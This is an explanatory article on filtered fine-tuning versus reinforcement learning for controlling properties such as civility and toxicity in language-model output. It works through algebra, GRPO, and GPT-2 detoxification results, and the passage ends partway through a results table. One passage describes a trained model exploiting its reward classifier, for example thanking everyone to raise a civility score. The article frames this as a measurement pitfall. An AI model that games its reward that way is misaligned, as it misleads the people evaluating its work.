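# Filtered fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning for controlling what a language model writes

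## The two ways of training a model toward a property

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers often want a model's writing to show some property, such as civility or accuracy, more often than it already does. They commonly use two training methods to do this. In filtered fine-tuning, developers keep only the example texts labeled as having the desired property and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

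The running example is an online forum whose operator wants a model that answers angry messages civilly. In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) studied a harder version of this task, replying to hateful comments on Reddit. They tried both training methods, along with two methods that involve no training. They judged a reply by what happened after it, counting it as good if the conversation stayed civil or if the person who posted the hateful comment came back without hate. The forum operator could label either the tone of the reply or the conversation that followed, and the procedures below would be the same.

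### A model as a distribution over texts

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After "The quick brown fox", the model outputs 32,000 probabilities, and a good model gives "jumps" the highest. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

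For any angry message, the model assigns some probability to civil replies and the rest to hostile, curt or irrelevant ones. Making the model more civil means shifting probability toward the civil replies. Training does this by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. All replies depend on the same parameters, so an adjustment meant for one reply also changes the probability of many others, including replies to messages unrelated to anger.

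A pretrained model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In an example from the online textbook RLHF Book, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" by naming George W. Bush, then went on to governors, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answered the same words in two plain sentences. A pretrained model may well follow an angry message with another angry message, because many threads go that way.

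An aligned model has had further training to follow instructions and to avoid harmful text. Patel describes part of this training as showing the model questions followed by good answers, and harmful requests followed by refusals. An aligned model probably answers most angry messages civilly already, so further training has less to improve and more to damage.

### Filtered fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning takes pairs of prompts and replies and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of each reply more probable after its prompt. As Patel points out, this is the same procedure as pretraining, applied to a much smaller and better set of texts. Filtered fine-tuning adds a selection step before this training.

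The forum operator first collects angry messages with replies to them. The operator then labels each reply civil or uncivil, using a person's judgment, a classifier or a record of what happened next, discards the uncivil replies and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The model never trains on the discarded replies, even as bad examples, so they become less likely only because other texts become more likely. Because the operator uses the labels only to select replies, fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every feature of the ones kept, including their length, slang, spelling mistakes and opinions.

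So it matters who wrote the replies. In the simplest form of the method, people did. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat, an aligned model from Meta, on Reddit exchanges that had turned out well. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) describes the general case, in which the dataset is fixed in advance and independent of the model, so it may consist largely of texts that the model would hardly ever have written. The same applies to text written by another model. For *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an earlier family of chat models, Meta drew samples only from the largest model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on them.

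The operator can also let the model write its own training text. In the procedure Patel describes, the current model generates several replies to each prompt, with enough randomness to vary them. A person or a scoring model ranks the replies, and the operator uses the best one or few for supervised fine-tuning. On a hard message, the best of ten replies may still be uncivil. Ranking would keep that reply, whereas a strict filter for civility would drop the message altogether. The gain is also limited if the operator samples only once. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that without negative examples, training keeps the model close to whatever produced the samples, and progress stops until someone samples again.

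Filtered fine-tuning can therefore be run in rounds, with each newly trained model supplying the samples for the next round. A typical round, as in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), fine-tunes the model on 2,048 texts, each the best of 32 candidates. Methods differ in which model they fine-tune each round. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) continues from the current model, whereas the related STaR method returns to the original pretrained model every time (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, 2025). *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, also restarts from the same base model each round and adds the new examples to the old ones to avoid drift. Drift is a concern because the standard loss does nothing to prevent it. According to *Agent Q* (2024), the only limit on drift is an implicit one, the number of training rounds.

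These procedures have several names, including rejection sampling, reinforced fine-tuning and filtered behaviour cloning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field, so readers often have to infer from the details which version a team used.

### Reinforcement learning

Here the model always trains on its own samples, and the bad ones count too. For the forum, one cycle looks like this:

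1. The model, as it currently is, writes one or more replies to an angry message.
2. A program, a classifier or a reward model gives each reply a number, the reward.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the model would ordinarily get on this message.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that replies above the baseline become more probable and replies below it less probable, with larger adjustments for larger differences.
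5. A penalty counts against the model as its probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence.

The cycle then repeats with fresh samples. The RLHF Book describes one to four parameter updates per batch of samples as common practice, whereas filtered fine-tuning typically makes many updates on one collection.

The reward often comes from a reward model. People find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write a good one, so developers collect these choices and train a model to give the preferred reply a higher score. The model can then score any number of new replies without anyone reading them, but it only approximates human judgement and makes errors of its own. The reward can also come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematical problem, or from a classifier. Hong and colleagues gave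 2 points if a classifier predicted little incivility in the following conversation, 1 for a medium amount and 0 for a lot.

The baseline is the score the model would have been expected to get on the same prompt anyway, and subtracting it makes the updates less noisy. For example, nearly any reply to a mild complaint would be civil, so a civil one gives the trainer very little information. Subtracting the baseline separates that case from a civil reply to a vicious insult, which may be the one to reinforce.

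PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which reads a partly written reply and predicts how much reward is still to come. This lets PPO give different tokens in the same reply different amounts of credit. PPO also limits each step by excluding a token from the update once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction the reward favours, until new samples arrive.

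GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, keeps the limit and drops the critic. The model writes a group of replies to the same message, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Suppose the classifier gives one of four replies a 1 and the other three a 0. The average is 0.25, so the civil reply is 0.75 above it and becomes more probable, while the other three are 0.25 below it and become less probable. The original algorithm also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards in the group. If all four replies are civil, or none is, every difference is zero and the message contributes no reward signal.

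The drift penalty in the cycle above is optional. The RLHF Book reports that many recent recipes for training on reasoning problems switch it off, so a paper that describes its method as reinforcement learning may not have used anything to keep the model close to its starting point. The border with filtered fine-tuning is also blurry. Xiong and colleagues call RAFT arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and Qin and Springenberg (2025) title their paper *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Filtering in rounds differs from PPO or GRPO in that it ignores the failures, redraws samples less often and has no explicit drift penalty, but a developer could easily change any of these. The difference between training a model on its own samples and training it on other people's text is probably larger. One reason, given in *Beyond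 Log Likelihood*, is that a model's samples are mostly texts to which it already assigns high probability, so training on them mainly adjusts existing behaviour.

Developers also use the two methods in sequence. Meta used only rejection sampling for Llama 2-Chat up to the fourth version, and then ran PPO on the resulting model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes filtered fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote four candidate solutions per question, and filtering left about a million examples. The developers trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these before the second stage.

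### Prompting and best-of-n

The forum operator might not need to train the model and could simply ask it for the kind of reply they want. Hong and colleagues added a clause to their instruction requesting a reply that would lead to low incivility in the rest of the conversation. An aligned model can often act on such a request, so a training method that does no better than the added clause has achieved very little.

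Best-of-n takes more compute. The model writes n replies, a classifier or reward model scores them, and the forum posts the one with the highest score, all without changing the model. Hong and colleagues did this with five and with ten replies, and picked one at random when none had the wanted label. *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, used up to 64 candidates. It calls the procedure rejection sampling, a name others use for the fine-tuning method.

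Best-of-n is a demanding comparison for reinforcement learning because both can use the same reward model, and in *WebGPT* best-of-n came out ahead. It also needs no tuning of training settings, but the operator has to generate n replies every time someone posts an angry message. Fine-tuning a model on its own best samples moves that extra generation into training, and aims to get most of the benefit afterwards from a single reply. The Llama 2 team estimated the possible benefit from the gap between the highest and the median reward among several samples for the same prompt.

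The simple method needs as much care as the elaborate one, because nearly any new method looks good against a carelessly tuned baseline. *WebGPT* stresses this for its own baseline, a model trained to imitate human demonstrations.

### What "better control" can mean

The most obvious measure is the rate of the property, which here is the share of civil replies to messages not used in training. An empty reply would count as civil, and Llama2-7b-chat sometimes returned one to a hateful comment, so Hong and colleagues also report the share of non-empty replies.

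Control also involves precision, which means changing the wanted property without changing others. A model could become civil by agreeing with every angry user, or by writing three paragraphs where one would do. Patel notes that a scorer that gives slightly higher scores to long answers can train a model to be long-winded. To measure precision, an evaluator has to score properties that training did not target, such as length, political slant or agreement with the user, before and after training. Human raters can also catch some of these side effects. Hong and colleagues asked theirs whether a reply suited the conversation and was relevant to the comment, as well as whether it seemed likely to stop the spread of hate.

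Automatic measures of the text's quality cover grammar, repetition and focus. Diversity measures count how many different words and word sequences appear across the replies, so they would reveal a model that gives everyone the same polite formula. Overlap with replies written by people should be used with some caution when comparing methods, because it favours a model that has just trained on text by similar writers.

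*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) treats retained abilities as general abilities that the model acquired in pretraining and that fine-tuning did not target. Their loss, known as forgetting, can be measured by running the same unrelated tests on the model before and after training. For an aligned model, the tests should include its good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, because a narrow test of civility would not detect a change in that behaviour.

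Finally, the methods need different resources. Filtered fine-tuning on existing text needs labels and a fairly short training run. Fine-tuning on the model's own samples also requires generating them. In Patel's example, ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means a million replies, nine in ten of which are discarded. PPO uses every reply but can require four models at once (the one in training, its frozen copy, the reward model and the critic), while GRPO does not need the critic. Reinforcement learning also takes more tuning. Prompting needs almost no resources, and best-of-n needs extra compute when the model is used instead of during training.

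All five measurements depend on who or what does the measuring. They are particularly misleading when the classifier that supplied the reward also scores the result, because this favours the method that trained on its scores. Reinforcement learning increases whatever the classifier rewards, including its mistakes. If the classifier scores any reply containing "thank you for sharing" as civil, the trained model may well start thanking everyone, which would raise its score without improving its replies. Best-of-n has the same advantage, and so does filtered fine-tuning when that classifier chose the examples. A model trained on people's replies with recorded outcomes has had less opportunity to exploit this classifier's mistakes, so the comparison is biased against it.

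Hong and colleagues were in this position, since posting machine-written replies to real people to see what happened would have been difficult and, as they say, arguably unethical. They used their outcome classifiers both as the reward and as the main evaluation, and added ratings by two graduate assistants who did not know which method had produced which reply. Blind human ratings are one remedy, and a second classifier, trained on different data and not used to train the model, is another.

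## What each method converges to, and where they part

Suppose a model answers a particular angry message civilly 23% of the time. This share is the base rate, p. Suppose also, for now, that the label is always correct and the model writes all of its own training text. With unlimited samples and training, filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each converge to a definite distribution over replies, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra.

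### The two targets

Let S(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y, and let p be the probability that its reply is civil. The operator draws many replies and discards the uncivil ones, so each civil reply y appears among the rest with probability S(y)/p. This is the starting distribution restricted to civil replies, and supervised fine-tuning brings the model as close as possible to this distribution. In the ideal case, the model is always civil and keeps the relative probabilities of its civil replies, so a civil apology that was twice as likely as a civil explanation remains twice as likely.

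Every surviving reply is 1/p times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/p), which is 1.47 nats at p = 0.23 and 0.105 nats at p = 0.9. No model that is always civil can have a KL divergence from the starting model below ln(1/p).

For reinforcement learning, let a civil reply earn a reward of 1 and an uncivil one 0. Training maximises the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the starting model, where b is the weight of the penalty. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, give the solution in its general form: multiply the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/b), then rescale so that the total is one. Civil replies gain a factor of e^(1/b) and uncivil ones a factor of 1, so the share of civil replies becomes

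p·e^(1/b) / (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.23, this gives 69% civility at b = 0.5 and 94% at b = 0.25. These models lie 0.47 and 1.18 nats from the starting model, respectively. Going from 94% to 100% would add another 0.29 nats, and at b = 0.25 the penalty for that added distance is larger than the gain from six more points of civility.

The formula holds for each message separately, so applying it to an average base rate can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose half of the messages have a base rate of 3% and the other half 43%, for an average of 23%. At b = 0.5, the trained model would be civil 19% of the time on the first half and 85% on the second, or 52% overall. Applying the formula to the 23% average would give 69%.

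As b goes to 0, the factor e^(1/b) grows without limit and the share of civil replies approaches 100%. The proportions among civil replies do not change, so the limit is exactly the target distribution of filtering.

The correspondence also holds for larger values of b if the filter lets some uncivil replies through. If the operator keeps every civil reply and a random 13.5% of the uncivil ones, the kept collection is 69% civil and matches the reinforcement learning target at b = 0.5. Anil and colleagues prove a more general version, in which any filter that is more likely to keep higher-scoring samples solves a KL-penalised problem with a reshaped reward. For a strict filter, that reward is zero for a good text and minus infinity for a bad one. Their experiments use diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise step by step, but the proof applies to distributions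 in general, and they note that special cases were already known for language models. Best-of-n also fits this pattern. At p = 0.23, the best of five replies is civil 73% of the time and the best of ten 93%, so a model fine-tuned on the best of ten has nearly the same target as reinforcement learning at b = 0.25.

When b is exactly 0 rather than very small, there is no penalty, so every distribution that is always civil earns the full reward, including one that always produces the same polite sentence. Which of these distributions a training run reaches depends on its path, so the end point of a recipe that switches the penalty off is less certain than the limit as b approaches 0 suggests.

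With a perfect label and the model's own samples, the choice between the two methods barely affects which model training would ideally converge to. If one method does better in practice, the cause must be unfinished training, stale samples, a faulty label or text that the model didn't write. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider several explanations for the practical advantage of reinforcement learning and find most support for a gap between generating and verifying. Where judging a text is easier than writing one, a reward model is fairly easy to learn from preference data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that are optimal for some simple reward model. That would explain an advantage over fine-tuning directly on the recorded preferences, but not obviously an advantage over fine-tuning on fresh samples filtered with the same reward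 model.

### Filtered likelihood as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg make the relation between the two training objectives precise, using an inequality from older work on reinforcement learning. Let M(y) be the probability of reply y under the model in training, and R(y) its reward. The expected reward J is the sum of M(y)·R(y) over all replies. To estimate it from samples that the starting model wrote, one weights each sample by how much more or less probable it has since become:

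J = average over S of [M(y)/S(y)]·R(y)

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + ln x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting the ratio M(y)/S(y) in place of x gives

J ≥ average over S of R(y)·[1 + ln M(y) − ln S(y)]

S(y) stays fixed during training, and R(y) is zero for every discarded reply. Training can therefore change only p times the average log-probability of the kept replies, which filtered fine-tuning maximises. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) write the factor p explicitly in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Equality requires a ratio of one, so the bound is tight only at the distribution that supplied the samples and loosens as the model moves away from it.

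How loose the bound is depends on the base rate p. At the filtered target, every kept reply has a ratio of 1/p, so the bound equals p·(1 + ln(1/p)), while the model's true expected reward is 1. With p = 0.23 the bound is 0.57. With p = 0.9 it is 0.995, so the looseness hardly matters for a model that is already civil most of the time.

Even at p = 0.23, the model that maximises the bound also earns the full reward if the label is perfect and training runs to the end. This may not hold when the same text succeeds on some occasions and fails on others. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The left one pays out half of the time and the right one always does. If the starting model pulls each equally often, then on average two of every four pulls go left, and one of those pays out, while both right pulls do. The filter keeps one left pull and two right ones, so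 the fine-tuned model pulls right two times in three. Its success rate rises from 75% to 83%. The best policy is to pull right every time, and reinforcement learning with a weak penalty moves toward that.

The forum operator faces this problem when the label records what happened after a reply, because a mediocre reply sometimes calms a user down and a good one sometimes fails. One round of filtering keeps replies in proportion to how often they work, whereas reinforcement learning increasingly favours the reply that works most often. The two methods therefore converge to the same result only if the label depends on the text alone. Repeating the filtering with fresh samples each round narrows the difference, as the share of left pulls falls from a half to a third, a fifth and then a ninth.

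Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to weight each kept example by its probability under a slightly older copy of the model in training, divided by its probability under the original sampler. As that copy approaches the current model, the training objective approaches the true one. Each weight is a product over all the tokens in a text and can become extreme, so they limited each token's weight to between 0.2 and 1.8 in the language-model experiments. They report that weighting beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same reasoning data, scoring 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

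But a tighter bound does not guarantee a better model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes a simpler scheme called dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each training text by the model's current probability for it. Zhu and colleagues prove that this also tightens the bound, but they point out that it creates a feedback loop in which texts that are already probable get more weight and become still more probable, while the rest become less so. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama 2 7B on 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% after dynamic fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty to dynamic fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 42.0%. The penalty alone cannot explain that result, because ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty reached only 31.0%. On mathematics, starting from Qwen2.5-7B,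 dynamic fine-tuning scored 27.8% even without a penalty, against 16.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. These experiments used fixed training texts that the models had not written, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering a model's own samples.

### What negative examples add

At the first step, the two methods push the model in the same direction. The reinforcement learning update averages the reward times the gradient of the log-probability over the model's own samples. With a 0/1 reward, the uncivil samples contribute nothing, so the update equals p times the filtered update. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes supervised fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning update on a fixed set of texts, with the advantage (the reward minus the baseline) set to +1 for every token.

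Subtracting a baseline, here 0.23, makes the model learn from failures too, because an uncivil reply then counts as −0.23 instead of 0. Averaged over fresh samples, the baseline doesn't change the size or direction of the update. If a model's only adjustable number is the log-odds of a civil reply, and p is the probability of one, the expected update is p(1 − p), or 0.177 at p = 0.23, with or without the baseline. Without the baseline, the update comes entirely from civil samples, while with it 77% comes from civil samples and 23% from uncivil ones. At p = 0.9, with the baseline also at 0.9, uncivil samples supply 90% of the update although they are only a tenth of the samples.

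On stale samples, the baseline does affect training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that a positive baseline drives the model away from the distribution that produced the samples, while a negative one keeps the model close to it. Driving the model away can speed up learning, but it can also ruin the model's parameters, because a log-probability has no lower limit and training can keep pushing down the same bad reply indefinitely. Fresh sampling prevents this because a reply that has become improbable is rarely sampled again. The paper's algorithm provides a similar safeguard for stale samples by reducing the weight of a bad reply as the current model becomes less likely to write it.

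Filtered fine-tuning leaves the failures out of training, but this does not ensure that they become rarer. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on only the preferred reply from each pair made the rejected reply more probable too. The two replies answer the same prompt and probably share much of their wording, so training on one also affects the other. DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on both replies and raises the preferred one relative to the rejected one, widened the gap between their probabilities more than fine-tuning on preferred replies did. With a small model, however, DPO made both replies less probable and replies in neither set more probable, so training against bad text does not determine what the model writes instead.

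### What fresh samples add

Tajwar and colleagues also tested when a developer needs to keep drawing new samples. In their simplest problem, a model wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and a known formula set the reward. The starting model rarely wrote the best answers in one version of the problem, while in the other they were close to its most common answers. The researchers trained on the best of several samples and varied how often they drew new ones. Drawing new samples often helped in both versions, but using old samples did much less harm when the best answers were close to the starting model's most common ones.

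A similar pattern appeared in language models when the property was reply length. When shorter was always better, PPO with fresher samples shortened the replies faster. When the best length was the average one, fresher samples made little difference. The benefit of negative examples also depended on the task. DPO, which uses them, clearly beat fine-tuning on preferred replies in the short-reply task, but the two were about equal in the average-length task.

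The more realistic tests used preferences between ordinary replies to instructions. The starting model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote two replies to each prompt, and a reward model labeled one as preferred. Both reinforcement learning and a weighted form of supervised training scored higher with fresher samples. Because the same reward model also scored the results, with no human ratings, the experiment is better evidence of how the settings rank than of how good the replies became.

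Generating fresh samples takes computing time, which a developer can reduce by training on each batch more than once. PPO did about as well with eight passes over a batch as with one. Training on the best of several samples improved with a second pass but got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's limit on the size of each step. Plain likelihood training has no such limit, and it keeps pulling the model back toward the older version that generated the batch.

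Tajwar and colleagues' theoretical explanation is based on the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training on a fixed collection minimises the forward KL, the divergence from the target to the model, which weights each text by its probability under the target. On-policy training minimises the reverse KL, from the model to the target, where the weight is how often the model currently writes the text. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target, but minimising them changes the model in different ways during training. The table applies the paper's one-step formulas to an invented case with three possible replies. The pushes are changes in log-probability, before multiplying by the learning rate and rescaling.

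| Reply | Model now | Target | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (civil) | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.42 |
| Apology (civil) | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Insult | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.58 |

Both versions reduce the probability of the insult about equally fast. The forward KL does more to raise the probability of the apology, which the model rarely gives, while the reverse KL favors the explanation, which the model already gives fairly often. Committing to one good reply usually improves the success rate faster, but it delays variety, and a run that stops early, as real runs usually do, may never get the variety back. The formulas assume that training can adjust each reply independently, which is false of a language model. Tajwar and colleagues also say that they offer no rigorous statistical guarantees.

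On this account, filtered fine-tuning with frequent fresh samples belongs with reinforcement learning, since it also trains on what the model currently writes. If the starting model already gives plenty of good replies, one round of filtering may be enough. If good replies are rare, fresh samples and negative examples should both help. Tajwar and colleagues found that combining them worked better than using either alone. Later experiments measure the size of these effects on problems with checkable answers.

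### The ceiling when other people wrote the text

When the model writes its own training text, a filter that does better than chance can only improve on what the model already does. When other people wrote the text, the target is whatever remains of their writing after filtering, and it doesn't depend on the starting model.

Suppose the forum has an archive of 1,000 replies, of which 27% led to a civil conversation. The operator has no record of the outcomes and uses a classifier, which passes 70% of the replies that led to a civil conversation and 30% of those that did not. The classifier therefore passes 189 of the 270 good replies and 219 of the other 730. Of the 408 replies kept, about 46% led to a civil conversation.

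A model that learned to imitate this set perfectly would succeed 46% of the time, a large improvement for a model that starts at 20%. But a model that already succeeds 54% of the time would get worse, moving closer to 46% the more thoroughly it learned. A larger archive of the same quality would not help. For the 54% model to break even, the classifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 30% to about 22%.

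The result is different if the same classifier filters the model's own replies. Of 1,000 replies from the model that starts at 54%, 540 are good. The classifier passes 378 of those and 138 of the other 460, so 73% of the kept replies are good. Reinforcement learning with this classifier as the reward also raises the model's share of good replies from 54%. In this example, whether the model improves depends on who wrote the text it trains on, and either training method would work on the model's own text.

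Repeated rounds can get beyond 73% if the classifier's errors are random and independent each time. A second round of filtering fresh samples then reaches 86%, and a third reaches 94%. If the classifier always misjudges the same replies, a second round achieves nothing, because every reply that passed once will pass again. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. It also converges to 73% with a very small KL penalty, and with no penalty it may settle on replies that the classifier consistently gets wrong, which is the over-optimisation discussed in a later section.

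Fine-tuning on other people's text also changes the model in ways that have little to do with the property. *On the Generalization of SFT* shows that a supervised update equals a reinforcement learning update in which the reward for the given text is one divided by its probability under the model. The division cancels out how rarely the model would have written the text, so an unfamiliar reply still has its full effect, whereas on-policy training would almost never have sampled it. For each token in the text, the push on its score is one minus its probability, which is 0.99 for a token the model gave a 1% chance and 0.01 for one it gave 99%. Training is therefore strongest where the archive's users write least like the model, which is one way forgetting happens.

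The same feature makes text from people or a stronger model valuable when the model almost never succeeds on its own. If one sample in a thousand succeeds, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and both filtering and reinforcement learning would spend nearly all their computation on failures. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples from these other sources could raise the success rate enough for on-policy training to start working.

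### When the starting model is already good

A high base rate also gives reinforcement learning less information, because GRPO gets no reward signal from a group whose replies are all good. At p = 0.9 with eight replies per group, the chance of this is 0.9^8, or 43%, and the operator still has to generate and score those replies.

| Base rate p | ln(1/p), in nats | Good replies at b = 0.5 | Good replies at b = 0.25 | Groups of eight with no reward signal |
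|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 28% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.23 | 1.47 | 69% | 94% | 12% |
| 0.54 | 0.62 | 90% | 98% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 98.5% | 99.8% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 99.9% | 99.98% | 92% |

At the top of the table, nearly all the groups that give no gradient are ones where every sample failed, and at the bottom nearly all are ones where every sample succeeded. GRPO uses its samples most efficiently when the model succeeds about half the time.

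In a group with seven good replies and one bad one, the average reward is 0.875. Each good reply gets an advantage of +0.125 and the bad one gets −0.875, so the single failure counts as much as the seven successes together. A strict filter would discard that failure and fine-tune on the seven successes, which are mostly what the model would have written anyway. The filter's target is still sound, but for a model that already succeeds 90% of the time, it is only 0.105 nats away and offers at most ten points of improvement. A modest bias in the label, or some text by less skilful writers, could easily outweigh that gain.

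Larger groups help somewhat. At p = 0.9, the share of all-good groups falls to 19% with 16 replies and 3% with 32, but each message takes two or four times as many samples. Finding messages that the model still handles badly and training mostly on those may take less compute.

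## Making an unaligned model less toxic

Both methods can improve a model more when it has had no training in how to behave. The standard example is GPT-2, which OpenAI pretrained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-2 sometimes continues a harmless sentence with an insult. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried to stop this with filtered text, PPO and a hybrid of the two. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but they compare the methods on the same starting model.

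### Measuring toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the usual test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from sentences in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus. They scored the sentences with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, which defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the threshold for toxicity is 0.5. The team drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not.

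The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. On the non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they can be high even when few continuations are toxic. If every prompt were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would mean that only 2.6% of continuations were toxic. Prompts differ in risk, so the true share is higher, but most of what GPT-2 writes after a non-toxic prompt is probably already acceptable.

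Perspective also makes mistakes. When Gehman and colleagues judged small samples by hand, they agreed with it on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's texts. Perspective tends to give higher toxicity scores to text with signs of African American English, so a model could improve its score by avoiding the dialect without becoming more polite.

### Training on the least toxic web pages

Gehman and colleagues used a simple form of filtered fine-tuning. They scored OpenWebText with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000 documents) and continued pretraining GPT-2 on them for three passes. Later papers call the method DAPT, for domain-adaptive pretraining. Web authors wrote the training text, and Perspective scored both that text and the tuned model's output.

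Toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts. The model still predicted ordinary web text about as well as before. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose only from 18.0 to 18.6. Training on the most toxic documents instead raised toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.77, so the choice of documents mattered.

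Still, 0.23 is high given the training data. The kept documents had an average toxicity score of 0.02, so a model that always wrote like them would hardly ever be toxic. A likely reason is that calm documents seldom contain anything like the provocative half-sentences in the test, so the model gets little training in continuing them calmly. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic text in pretraining, or that toxic examples are harder to unlearn.

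Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, repeated the procedure on GPT-2 Large, which has about six times as many parameters, and got a smaller reduction in toxicity probability, from 0.52 to 0.36. Fine-tuning the same model on about 1.4 million online comments that no human annotator had marked as toxic lowered it only to 0.46. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on non-toxic comments from the same kind of source, and toxicity rose slightly, from 59% to 61% over the full set of prompts. People labelled the comments, so careless labelling is an unlikely explanation. Online comments may be combative even when they aren't toxic, and the model learns that style too.

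### Quark: sorting the model's own samples

Another option is to keep the toxic text and label it. Gehman and colleagues tried this by continuing GPT-2's training on a random sample of web documents, each labeled at the start as toxic or non-toxic. They then put the non-toxic label before every test prompt. Toxicity probability fell only from 0.48 to 0.44.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applies tags to the model's own writing and repeats the process. GPT-2 Large first writes continuations for 85,000 training prompts, and Perspective scores their toxicity. A program sorts the whole collection by score into five equal bands and puts the band's tag in front of each prompt. The model trains on all five bands with the ordinary next-token loss, so it learns to write its most toxic text after the worst band's tag and its least toxic text after the best band's tag.

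The model then writes new continuations with the best tag in front of each prompt. The program adds these to the collection and sorts everything again. A text that started in the top band can drop into a lower one as better texts arrive, so the standard for the best tag keeps rising. Lu and colleagues collected new samples 16 times over 8,000 parameter updates and used a KL penalty. When someone uses the finished model, the best tag goes in front of the prompt.

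Quark combines features of both methods. It uses the loss of supervised fine-tuning, with no critic or baseline, and training doesn't directly lower the probability of any text. But as in reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own fresh samples, and it learns from failures too. PPO makes a toxic continuation less probable, whereas Quark trains the model to write it after a tag that nobody will use to generate text. Without the tags and the four lower bands, Quark would be filtered fine-tuning repeated in rounds.

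Lu and colleagues tested almost exactly that on validation prompts. Full Quark had a toxicity probability of 0.035. Training on the best band alone gave 0.146 without tags and 0.014 with the best tag, but the tagged version's text became much less diverse, with the ratio of distinct two-token sequences to text length falling from 0.79 to 0.43. A tag that never changes carries no information, so the two variants should behave nearly alike, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why they differ so much. Neither variant's toxicity figure is a very reliable estimate of what filtering a model's own samples achieves here, though both are far below the 0.36 that Liu and colleagues got from filtered web text.

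Fresh samples also mattered. When the researchers kept all the bands and tags but drew every sample from the original GPT-2, the toxicity probability was 0.183.

### The four models compared

The main results are for non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and for WritingPrompts, a creative writing dataset that none of the methods used for training. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 XL, a larger model, predicts the output, and a lower value is supposed to indicate more fluent text. Diversity is the number of distinct two-token and three-token sequences relative to the output's length.

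| Model | Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity (two / three tokens) |
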